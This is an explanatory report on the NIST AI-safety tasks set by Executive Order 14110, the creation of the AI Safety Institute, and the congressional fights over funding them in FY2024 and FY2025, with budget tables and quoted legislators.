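# NIST's AI safety duties under Executive Order 14110 and the money to carry them out

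## What the order asked of NIST, and why it brought no money

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed US government agencies on the safe development and use of artificial intelligence. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions in the order, involving over 50 federal bodies. This summary, report R47843, comes from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the non-partisan office that writes policy analysis for members of Congress. Much of the technical work on AI safety fell to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a little under fifteen months after it was signed (CRS, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

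NIST runs laboratories, develops methods of measurement and helps industry agree on technical standards. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market, and its guidance is voluntary unless a regulator, a customer or a law requires it. Before the order, its best-known work on AI was the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Congress had asked for the framework in a January 2021 law, now section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. That section also lets NIST study the safety and robustness of AI systems, develop benchmarks and auditing methods, and set up testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing).

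NIST already had the legal power to do most of what the order required. The order made that work mandatory and set deadlines in days, using "shall" where the statute mostly provides that the director of NIST "may" support a line of research.

### The tasks and their deadlines

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directs the Secretary of Commerce in four places to act through the director of NIST. It gives the Secretary two other assignments, on synthetic content and on global standards, with no instruction to use NIST. NIST's inventory of its AI duties, *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, lists both, so the table includes them too. The table is in order of deadline, with calendar dates that Harris and Jaikaran calculated from the number of days the order allowed.

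| Deadline | Section | Given to | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2024 | 4.4(b)(ii) | NIST | Begin work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| 26 June 2024 | 4.5(a) | Commerce | Report on ways to label, detect and trace AI-generated content |
| 26 June 2024 | 10.1(d)(i) | NIST | Guidelines and tools to help agencies manage the risks of their own AI |
| 26 July 2024 | 4.1(a) | NIST | Safety guidelines, a generative AI companion to the framework, secure software practices, evaluation guidance, testing environments |
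| 26 July 2024 | 11(b)(i) | Commerce | Plan for promoting AI standards abroad |
| 29 October 2024 | 9(b) | NIST | Guidelines for agencies on evaluating a privacy-enhancing technology, differential privacy |
| 23 December 2024 | 4.5(b) | Commerce | Guidance on authenticating content and detecting synthetic content |
| 22 January 2025 | 11(b)(ii) | Commerce | Report to the President on action under the standards plan |

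The last two dates assume that Commerce delivered the preceding document on time. The final one fell two days after the revocation.

Section 4.1(a) contained most of the work. It called for two companion documents. One would apply the Risk Management Framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, and the other would supplement NIST's existing guide on writing secure software. NIST also had to launch an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, focusing on those that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. These were mainly for developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order uses that term for large, general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well,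 at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception.

These items differ a good deal in cost. A companion document takes experts, drafts and a round of consultation, and then it is finished. The testing environments, however, need computing power and staff for as long as anyone uses them. NIST was to develop them and help ensure that they were available, together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

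NIST had also already begun work on some of the paper tasks. At a workshop on 17 November 2023, its director, Laurie Locascio, thanked participants for their part in a public working group on generative AI (NIST, 2023). She acknowledged that the list of work ahead could look like "a daunting set of challenges".

The remaining NIST tasks were narrower. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order can check who is buying and whether the requested sequence is dangerous. Section 4.4(b)(ii) asked NIST to work with them on specifications, database practices and technical guides for these checks. NIST only had to "initiate an effort to engage" with industry by 27 April 2024, although the entry in Harris and Jaikaran reads as though the specifications themselves were due then. The timetable was awkward because a White House framework was supposed to inform NIST's effort, but the order set the same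 180-day limit for both.

Harris and Jaikaran's entry for section 9(b) is likewise broader than the order's text. It describes guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies in general, but the order specifies one of them, differential privacy, which puts a provable limit on what shared statistics can reveal about any one person. The deadline in section 10.1(d)(i) had a different starting date, giving NIST 90 days after the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued rules for agencies' own use of AI. OMB did so on 28 March 2024.

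Much of Commerce's work under the order fell outside NIST. Section 4.2 told the Secretary to make companies report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters, and to propose rules for cloud providers with foreign customers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration was to report on models whose weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) are publicly available, and the patent office was to issue guidance on AI and inventions. NIST's work did affect the company reports, because developers had to disclose how their models performed in red-team tests based on its guidance. Until that guidance existed, they were to report the results of any relevant tests they had run on a list of dangers that included biological weapons and self-replication. Late guidance would therefore not have stopped the reports, but the government would have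 had to compare results from tests that each company had designed for itself.

### Where the AI Safety Institute came from

The order does not mention an AI Safety Institute. The most similar name in it is the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, a separate advisory committee to the Department of Homeland Security.

The administration announced the institute two days after the order, while Vice President Kamala Harris was in Britain for a speech and the British government's AI Safety Summit. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) listed the new institute, to be housed inside NIST, first. The Department of Commerce (2023) said it was acting "at the direction of President Biden" and that the institute would support the duties the order had given the department. The institute was thus the administration's way of doing the work, but the order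 did not require it and would have allowed NIST to meet every deadline through its existing laboratories.

The distinction affects cost estimates because the plans for the institute went further than the order did. Under section 4.1(a), NIST mainly helps others test AI models, by writing guidelines for developers and helping to provide places to test. According to the White House fact sheet, the institute would conduct evaluations itself, including red-teaming, and exchange information with a planned British counterpart. The White House also expected regulators to draw on the institute's technical guidance when they considered rules and enforcement. An estimate of what "the order" would cost NIST may or may not include this wider programme.

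No act of Congress had created the institute. NIST could open it because section 278h-1 already covered the kind of work it would do. The agency relied on that provision, among others, when it published *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) on 2 November 2023, a notice inviting outside organizations to join a research partnership attached to the institute. Relying on existing authority was quick, but it meant later officials could reshape the institute without asking Congress. In early 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. In June 2025, under the next administration, Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

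### Why an order cannot pay for itself

A president can tell an agency what to do but cannot give it money to do it. The Constitution allows spending from the Treasury only under appropriations made by law, and only Congress makes law. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), another CRS report, describes how Congress splits this work between two kinds of law. An authorization creates or continues an office or programme and defines what it may do. It may also recommend or cap its funding. An appropriation lets the agency spend money for stated purposes and usually for a stated period. Some programmes, mostly large entitlements, get their money directly from the authorizing law, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*, but NIST's AI work is not among them.

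The institute shows how a law can authorize work without providing money for it. Section 278h-1 gave NIST the authority to do the institute's work. In the same section, Congress authorized $85.18 million for fiscal year (FY) 2024 and $93.7 million for FY2025 for all of NIST's activities under the provision. The institute did not yet exist when Congress set those figures. NIST could not spend either sum until an appropriations act provided the funds, and Congress was free to provide less.

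The figures were also old. Congress set them in January 2021, starting at $64 million and rising by a tenth each year, and left them unchanged when it amended the section in August 2022 to add testbeds. An appropriation well above these amounts would have faced a procedural obstacle. Under House rules, as Saturno explains, money beyond an authorized limit counts as unauthorized, and an executive order does not by itself count as an authorization. But the Constitution does not impose these rules, and if Congress enacts the larger sum anyway, the agency can spend it.

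The order's closing provisions reflect all this. Section 13(b) makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST's deadlines were binding only as far as NIST had money it could lawfully use. If funds ran short, the work would probably be late or less thorough. No outside party could use the order to sue over that, because Section 13(c) says the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

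In a few places the order directs how agencies use money they already had. It tells the Small Business Administration to prioritise AI training and support when awarding up to $2 million in prize funds, and it asks the board of a government technology fund to consider favouring AI projects. It does nothing comparable for NIST's safety tasks. The CRS tables have columns for the lead agency, due date, section and notes, but none for cost.

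The order also came too late to shape NIST's budget request for FY2024. That fiscal year had begun on 1 October 2023, 29 days before Biden signed the order, and agencies had written their requests long before. The National Science Foundation's request, which Harris and Jaikaran cite, is dated 13 March 2023; NIST's was part of the same budget and also predated the order. Congress could still have added money, because it had not yet passed the regular spending bills for FY2024. It can also pass a supplemental appropriation mid-year, although the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* notes that in modern practice it typically does so for urgent and unforeseen needs such as natural disasters and military operations. Congress ended up cutting NIST's budget for the year.

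FY2025 was therefore the first year for which the administration could prepare a budget request with the order in mind, and it did ask for more money. But FY2025 began on 1 October 2024, after five of the eight deadlines in the table had passed, including the 26 July deadline for everything in section 4.1(a). Even if Congress had granted the request in full and on time, the money would have paid for continuing the work and its later stages, not for the first round of guidelines.

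An agency given new duties without new money can shift resources internally. NIST pays for its laboratories and its AI work from one account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), so people and money for the order's tasks had to come largely from other work in that account. NIST's ability to do this is limited because it can spend an appropriation only on the purposes Congress set for it.

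NIST also sought outside help within three days of the order. It wrote in its consortium notice that it wanted to use members' "additional resources and capabilities" to meet the order's requirements. The planned work closely followed section 4.1(a) and covered guidelines, benchmarks for harmful capabilities, red-teaming methods and testing environments. Members were to contribute expertise, models and data, infrastructure for joint projects, and space for visiting researchers and workshops. A year after the order, the Department of Commerce put the membership at about 280. The notice did not ask members for cash, and although a company's engineers could advise on a red-teaming guideline, they could not issue one in NIST's name. NIST needed its own staff for that, and had to pay them from whatever Congress had appropriated.

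## Who wanted new money for NIST, and who resisted

On 5 January 2024, a little over two months after Biden signed the order, four senators asked Senate appropriators to fund part of the work by putting $10 million for the AI Safety Institute into the FY2024 spending bill. They were Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell. In their letter, reproduced in full in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024), they expected NIST to spend the money on experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, testing environments, joint research and the institute's consortium. They did not mention the order, but presented the institute as a "cost-effective" way to keep the United States ahead in AI and to work with other countries after the British summit.

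Six House members, three from each party, made the same request to House appropriators in February, according to the Office of Representative Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer did not sign the senators' letter. But when the spending bill included "up to $10 million" for the institute, he welcomed the money in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-of-Its-Kind Funding* as a down payment that would help carry out the order.

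### The case for paying

By April the debate had moved on to FY2025, and more than 80 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked appropriators in both chambers to grant in full NIST's request for about $48 million in its laboratory account. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a science policy group, led the effort with four other organizations. The signers included Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They wanted NIST to produce technical standards, test methods and objective ways of evaluating AI, and feared that the cuts Congress had just made would put this work at risk. Dan Correa, the federation's chief executive, said that "to pinch pennies now would be a shortsighted mistake".

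Such a broad coalition is good evidence that people who disagree about much else in AI policy valued NIST's work. It is weaker evidence that $48 million was the right amount, because that figure came from NIST itself.

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, defended the request before the House Science Committee on 22 May 2024. According to Axios, she said NIST was on track to meet all of its deadlines under the order, but that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without additional funding. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether a 6% cut proposed by House Republicans would cost jobs. According to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024), Locascio replied that NIST would have to consider job cuts. She described the savings already made as "cutting to the bone". Lofgren complained that Congress had "cut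 NIST's budget and seems poised to do so again this year".

Locascio testified that NIST was on track to meet every deadline, so an appropriator could reasonably ask why it needed the extra money she was seeking. But she was warning about later costs, because NIST would have to keep paying for testing after it finished the first guidelines.

The institute's duties also grew after the hearing. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary safety testing, and required it to test at least two frontier models (the most advanced ones) within 180 days. Two days after the presidential election, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the institute's resources did not match this responsibility. Britain, the European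 Union, Canada and Singapore had all announced more money for similar bodies.

The centre asked for a law as well as money, because Commerce could otherwise narrow the institute's work or close it without consulting Congress. This concern proved partly right. The institute's name changed in June 2025, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that NIST had dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills listed in its agreements with the institute's research partners.

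### The case for restraint

The appropriators who cut NIST's budget made a general argument about federal spending. Hal Rogers, a Kentucky Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that funds Commerce, the Justice Department and the science agencies. "The fiscal situation facing the Nation requires Congress to make significant spending reductions," Rogers (2024) said in *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024*, a floor speech of 6 March. He acknowledged that "many agencies with important missions" would lose money. On this view, being useful does not exempt an agency from cuts, since nearly every agency can show that it is useful.

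Rogers and his colleagues also had to work within legal caps on spending. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023, which settled a dispute over the federal debt limit, limited the total that Congress could appropriate for FY2024 and FY2025. It became law almost five months before Biden gave NIST its new tasks.

The two parties disagreed about what they had agreed on spending caps, and the dispute affected how much the caps would limit agencies like NIST. The act allowed base spending to rise by 1% in FY2025, to $1,605.9 billion, according to the American Action Forum's *House Begins Work on FY 2025 Appropriations Bills*. In FY2024, however, non-defence agencies had also benefited from "side deals" that the parties had made outside the act's text. Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, promised to follow the law "with no side deals", The Hill reported.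 He also planned to protect defence, veterans and border security. "Everything else is going to get a haircut," he said in News 9's *House GOP Targets Swift Approval Of Appropriations Bills For 2025*, which put the effective cut to non-defence spending at 6% on average. Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that both sides had agreed to increase defence and non-defence spending by at least 1% each, and called on Republicans to keep to that agreement.

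The caps did not set NIST's own funding. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024) puts the non-defence total for Rogers's bill at $71.9 billion, and NIST's AI request was less than 0.1% of that. Appropriators could have funded it by cutting something else, but the same is true of any small programme, and a committee that made an exception for each would soon exceed its limit.

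Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, supported the institute's work but doubted that it needed much more money. His committee debated this on 11 September 2024, when it took up H.R. 9497, a bill to replace the institute with a permanent centre at NIST and authorize $10 million a year for the centre. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) includes a transcript.

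Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, told the committee that Britain had put more than $100 million into its own institute and Canada had pledged $50 million. She offered an amendment on the funding, then withdrew it to avoid delaying the bill. Lofgren supported the bill but said that it "significantly underfunds" the work. Lucas answered that $10 million a year matched what Congress had provided for FY2024 and was "more than enough to do its work at the present time". He said that removing the figure altogether would be "handing over a blank check".

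Lucas had a point about the foreign comparison, but for a reason he did not give. The British figure was largely start-up money, while the American one was an annual amount. He did note that the centre would be only a fraction of NIST's AI work. But he also said that NIST had spent just $5 million on all of its AI work in FY2024, which is hard to reconcile with the up to $10 million that Congress had set aside that year for the institute alone.

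Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the institute itself. His opening statement of 31 July 2024, published as the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He said large AI companies exaggerate dangers that are "all theoretical", place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy. He argued that this hurts smaller competitors and moves innovation to China. Cruz preferred laws aimed at specific harms, such as his bill against fake explicit images of real people. According to MeriTalk, he told the same meeting that the Senate's version of the legislation would write into law "a radical AI Safety Institute" controlled by White House political staff and people from large technology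 companies.

Cantwell, who chaired the committee, and Young replied that the institute's standards were voluntary. This answers only part of the objection, because voluntary guidance can still become the basis for later rules. The White House had said it expected this to happen, and Lofgren told the House committee in September that any future regulation would need NIST's expertise. Cruz's account of who benefits is less convincing. Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to fund NIST, but so did Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which support openly available models and would have little reason to help the largest companies shut out rivals.

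Opposition to the order was wider than opposition to NIST. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". But Rounds, a Republican, told Bloomberg Government that NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical AI services to the whole government (*Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, 2024).

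### Who does the work when NIST cannot

Some members of Congress were less concerned with the amount of money than with how NIST might try to make it go further. On 14 December 2023, before the requests for $10 million, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, including Lucas and Lofgren, wrote to NIST about research awards it was planning for the new institute.

*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* gives the fullest account of the letter. Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, said NIST officials told committee staff on 2 November that the agency intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. There had been no apparent competition, public posting or notice of available funding. NIST did not mention the plan at its public workshop on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December.

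The six members also criticised AI safety research. They wrote that outside groups in the field often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims", and that experts disagreed even about basic definitions. They told NIST to hold anyone it funded to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and said the work should not be "rushed at the expense of doing it right".

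The letter did not identify the groups. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the plan said one was the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. In a footnote, the members had cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. Senior RAND staff had contributed extensively to the order, so NIST would have been paying an organization that had helped write its instructions. RAND had also received more than $15 million that year for AI and biosecurity work from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that prioritizes preventing catastrophes. Some researchers think the evidence for those dangers is weak.

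NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. Its spokesperson would not say whether officials had told the committee about RAND on 2 November. On 19 December the agency published a request for outside advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models. It was unclear whether the request was a response to the letter, according to AIPressRoom's *America's Big AI Safety Plan Faces a Budget Crunch*, a partial repost of a WIRED article.

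The members' demands were reasonable but hard to meet on the order's timetable. An open competition takes time, and NIST had a little over seven months left before its main deadline in July 2024. It had few specialists of its own, so it could either work more slowly or rely on outsiders who already had the expertise. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who shared the committee's concerns about measurement, thought that NIST was the best hope for an impartial view of AI risk, but that it would need "more than mandates and well wishes".

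The companies that build AI models were the other obvious source of help. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face pointed out that they had far more resources than NIST. His colleague Margaret Mitchell added that their growing secrecy made the models harder to measure. With a larger budget, NIST could have hired more testers and bought computing time, but it would still have needed the companies' permission to examine an unreleased model. By November 2024 the institute was testing new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, under voluntary agreements with both companies.

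The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* proposes that Congress authorize an independent charity, with its own board, to raise private money and spend it on projects that support NIST's mission. The main model is the CDC Foundation, which has raised $2.2 billion for public health programmes since 1995. A NIST foundation could offer fellowships to compete with industry for talent, pay for rapid evaluations of new AI systems, or run large prize competitions, with fewer of the delays of government hiring and procurement.

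The federation acknowledged that donors had caused trouble at similar foundations. The National Football League was accused of trying to influence who would carry out a brain injury study it was funding through the foundation attached to the National Institutes of Health. Coca-Cola gave the CDC Foundation money for research on obesity and diet. For NIST's foundation, the federation proposed that donors have no say over projects and no promise that their gifts would fund a particular one. Donors would have to disclose any interest in the work, and the foundation's financial reports could not list them as anonymous. Other groups could give their views through an advisory board and public forums.

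These rules deal with direct interference. They would not stop a foundation from avoiding projects that might offend its largest donors, and they would not settle the House members' worries about outside influence. Indeed, Open Philanthropy was one of the funders the federation cited as evidence of philanthropic interest in AI. The foundation would also need an act of Congress, so it could not have helped NIST meet its first deadlines. The federation had helped lead the campaign for the $48 million, and it did not offer the foundation as a reason to appropriate less.

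### The attempts to authorize the institute

The Senate's version was S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, which Cantwell introduced on 18 April 2024 with Young and other members of both parties. It would have given the institute a statutory basis and duties including evaluations, red-teaming and voluntary guidelines. As introduced, it would also have doubled, from 15 to 30, the number of critical technical experts NIST could hire under a special pay authority. More than 45 organizations urged the Senate Commerce Committee to pass it, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*.

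The committee had postponed its vote several times by the end of July. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda, including one to replace S. 4178 entirely. He also tried to remove the section that established the institute, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*. The committee rejected most of his changes to the bill and approved it by voice vote on 31 July. Cantwell did not formally report it to the full Senate until 18 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

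Lucas's committee approved H.R. 9497 by voice vote in September. The two bills still differed on some basic points. The House sponsors wanted to call the new body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, but Lofgren thought the new name would cause needless confusion at home and abroad. The revised Senate bill required "the Director" to create the body without making clear which director, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024).

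Neither bill received a floor vote, and both lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025. This had several causes. Cruz's resistance and the late report used up time in the Senate, and by then Republicans were about to take control of the chamber and the White House, and Cruz was in line to chair the Commerce Committee. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) described a wider failure in which members made "lofty promises" on AI laws and funding but passed no large package.

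In June 2025, after the change of administration, CRS report R48555 still listed writing the institute's activities into law as something Congress "might consider" if it wanted to support AI development without new restrictions. The report did not recommend this option. Its framing is closer to Young's view of the institute, as help for industry that need not involve regulation, than to Cruz's.

On 27 April 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Both had sponsored the 2024 House bill. The new bill would establish the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law for six years. The centre would have no regulatory power, and no government agency could use information that companies shared with the centre to regulate them. These provisions partly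 address Cruz's objections. The bill authorizes $10 million for FY2027, the same annual amount Lofgren and Stevens had called too low in 2024, and the centre's creation would again be subject to the availability of appropriations.

The disagreement over money is about two questions of fact: how large the shortfall was and whether it harmed the work. Lucas thought $10 million a year was ample for the institute, while the 80 organizations wanted almost five times that for NIST's AI work as a whole. The harm is in question because NIST's own director said in May 2024 that the agency was meeting its deadlines.

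## How large the shortfall was, from budget requests to enacted law

Congress gave NIST $1,627.3 million for FY2023, the last full fiscal year before the order, and $1,460.0 million for FY2024, a drop of $167.3 million, or a little over 10%. More than half of the drop was in money that NIST could not have spent on AI or any other work of its own. Supporters of more money for NIST often quote the full drop. Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy group, cited it in a coalition letter to House appropriators as a source of "major operational challenges" for NIST's AI work.

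That money was for earmarks, which are sums that Congress puts in NIST's budget for named outside projects and NIST passes on to the recipients. NIST's *FY 2025*, a summary of the president's request for that year, lists earmarks of $394.8 million in FY2023, mostly for construction, and $303.0 million in FY2024. Without them, NIST's budget fell from $1,232.5 million to $1,157.0 million, a cut of about 6%. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* put the overall cut higher, at nearly 12%. NIST's summary leaves one-time supplemental funds out of the FY2023 total, which may explain the difference.

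NIST itself lost $75.5 million, of which $42.2 million came from building upkeep and $33.3 million from STRS, its laboratory account. Excluding earmarks, STRS was cut by 3.7%, but the account's total rose by 13% because its earmarks more than tripled.

The table follows the money through FY2025, in millions of dollars.

| | NIST total | STRS total | Earmarks in STRS | STRS without earmarks | Provision for AI |
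|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 enacted | 1,627.3 | 953.0 | 62.5 | 890.5 | – |
| FY2024 enacted | 1,460.0 | 1,080.0 | 222.8 | 857.2 | Up to 10.0 for the institute, from within STRS |
| FY2025 request | 1,498.5 | 975.0 | 0 | 975.0 | Increase of 47.7 |
| FY2025 House bill | 1,415.0 | 1,003.0 | 245.7 | 757.3 | Support for AI research, no sum named |
| FY2025 Senate bill | about 1,530 | about 1,060 | about 90 | about 970 | Up to the request |
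| FY2025 enacted | 1,157.0 | 857.2 | 0 | 857.2 | Up to 10.0 for the institute, from within STRS |

The House figures come from the House Appropriations Committee (2024) and the Senate figures from the Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update*. The association gives rounded totals and says only that STRS would grow by over 13% without earmarks, so the Senate row is approximate. The last row shows the FY2024 amounts minus earmarks.

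NIST sometimes labels the STRS money without earmarks "Laboratory Programs", but that money also pays for corporate services and standards coordination. None of the totals include the billions of dollars for the semiconductor industry that NIST was handling under the CHIPS Act of 2022.

The House bill offered $28 million more for STRS than the administration had requested, but earmarks make that comparison misleading. The committee reserved $245.7 million of the account for outside projects, which left NIST almost $100 million less for its own work than in FY2024, a cut of 12%. In its report, the committee praised NIST's work on AI and biosecurity and encouraged more red-teaming, but it did not mention the AI Safety Institute in the section on NIST. The Senate committee was more generous, but it used the words "up to" for the AI money, which set a maximum without guaranteeing any funding.

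### The $10 million for the institute

NIST treated the "up to $10 million" for the institute in the FY2024 law as permission to move money it already had. Senate Democrats had announced it as the first funding of its kind, which suggests an addition to NIST's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a presentation by the acting director of the agency's Program Coordination Office, includes the line "Reprogram up to $10M of the $857M for U.S. AI Safety Institute". Reprogramming shifts money from one activity to another within the same account.

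Funding the institute could have deepened the cut to the rest of the account. STRS had $890.5 million for NIST's own work in FY2023 and $857.2 million in FY2024, a drop of $33.3 million. If the institute took its full $10 million, $847.2 million was left for everything else, which was $43.3 million, or 4.9%, less than in FY2023. This is an upper limit because NIST did not have to spend the whole $10 million on the institute, and if the institute took over projects that NIST was already paying for, less money would have had to come from elsewhere.

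NIST also had limited choice about what to cut. Szakal listed 16 areas that NIST would keep at their FY2023 funding, in line with the spending bill and the statements explaining it, so savings had to come largely from other areas. The 16 ranged from quantum information science and cybersecurity to research on pyrrhotite, a mineral that can make concrete foundations crumble.

The institute did get $10 million from outside NIST's appropriation in July 2024, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government. The order had asked the fund's board to consider favouring AI projects. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the fund, said in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) that the money was for building evaluation tools, testing models and issuing guidance. GSA argued that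 federal agencies had no standard process for evaluating AI systems before using them.

Haley Stevens welcomed the grant but told FedScoop that it was a one-time payment and that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She added that Congress had not provided the additional $10 million she and Jay Obernolte had requested. Her account is consistent with NIST's reading of the FY2024 law, which is that Congress set a maximum for the institute but did not enlarge the account that would pay for it.

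### What the FY2025 request would have bought

The Department of Commerce's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress*, published in March 2024, started from a base of $35.0 million and 28 positions for NIST's AI work and requested another $47.7 million and 44 positions. The total of $82.7 million would have been below the $93.7 million that Congress had authorized for such work in FY2025. The $35.0 million base is further reason to doubt Frank Lucas's figure of $5 million for NIST's AI spending in FY2024.

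Only $5.7 million of the increase was for the pay and benefits of new employees. The department planned to spend well over half of the new money on grants ($14.0 million) and research and development contracts ($13.5 million), and another $2.8 million on equipment. NIST thus intended to pay outsiders for much of the extra work, despite the House Science Committee's earlier concerns about its research awards.

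The 44 positions were for 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists, 10 social scientists, four programme managers and four support staff. Salaries for the most senior scientists and specialists would have been about $164,000. Since hiring takes time, the department expected the new staff to do only 33 full-time years of work in the first year.

With this money, NIST promised to use new testing facilities to evaluate three benchmarks in FY2025, rising to 12 in FY2029. Without it, the forecast was zero in every year. These forecasts don't prove that NIST needed the money, because the department chose the measure itself, in a document meant to persuade Congress to pay. A forecast of how many guidelines NIST could publish without the increase would have been a better test, since NIST was already writing several of them.

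Other figures for the same budget can make the request look larger than it was. The $50 million sometimes quoted for the institute appears to be NIST's $47.7 million increase rounded up, but the Department of Commerce divided that increase between the institute and NIST's wider research, standards and testing work, and did not say how much each would get. The $65 million sometimes quoted is for AI across the whole department. If it includes NIST's increase, about $17 million was for other parts of the department.

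The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2024), report R48307, describes the $47.7 million as money for activities that the order assigned to NIST. The department described the purpose more broadly. It requested the money "in alignment with and to expand upon" those parts of the order, and its plans included helping organizations use the AI Risk Management Framework, which predated the order.

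The order and the budget submission do not give a cost for each task, and neither do the Congressional Research Service's reports on them. The request is therefore only a proxy for what NIST needed. It probably overstates the cost of the order's tasks alone, because it includes the wider programme for the institute and most of the deadlines fell before FY2025 began. But it may also understate what NIST needed, because NIST has to fit its proposals to the priorities of the Commerce Department and the White House. Szakal also noted that the spending caps in the Fiscal Responsibility Act limited the money available.

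### Why granting the AI increase would have cost more than $47.7 million

The department prepared its request before Congress had settled the FY2024 budget and assumed that NIST's funding would stay at the level of a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded at roughly the previous year's level. For STRS, that level was $890.5 million without earmarks. Congress then provided $857.2 million.

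The $975.0 million requested for STRS was $117.8 million more than NIST had for its own work in FY2024. Only $47.7 million of that increase was for AI. Another $33.3 million would have restored what Congress had just cut, $26.0 million was for inflation, and most of the rest was for quantum research. Congress could have funded the AI increase alone, but NIST would then have expanded its AI work while other laboratories absorbed both the earlier cut and rising costs.

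The administration's FY2025 request appears to cut STRS by $105 million because it includes no earmarks. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) lists STRS as one of only two Commerce accounts for which the administration asked for less than in FY2024.

### What Congress enacted for FY2025

Neither the House bill nor the Senate bill became law. In March 2025, nearly halfway through the fiscal year and two months after Trump revoked the order, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution for FY2025. It held most accounts at their FY2024 levels and removed the earmarks, according to the Congressional Research Service. STRS therefore stayed at $857.2 million. NIST's total fell by 21%, to $1,157.0 million, because the earmarks were removed, but the agency's own funding did not change from the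 year before.

NIST received none of the $47.7 million increase requested for FY2025, so the shortfall measured against the request was the full amount. Counting the July 2024 grant from the technology fund towards that year would reduce the shortfall to $37.7 million. The provision for the institute carried over, so NIST could again use up to $10 million from STRS for it, but this was not new money and does not reduce the shortfall.

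Keeping the budget level also meant a loss in real terms. The department had requested $26.0 million for inflation, which it estimated STRS would need just to continue existing programmes.

No similar calculation is possible for FY2024, because the administration had not requested money for the order's tasks. The budget record shows how much NIST lost that year, but not how much it would have needed to carry them out.

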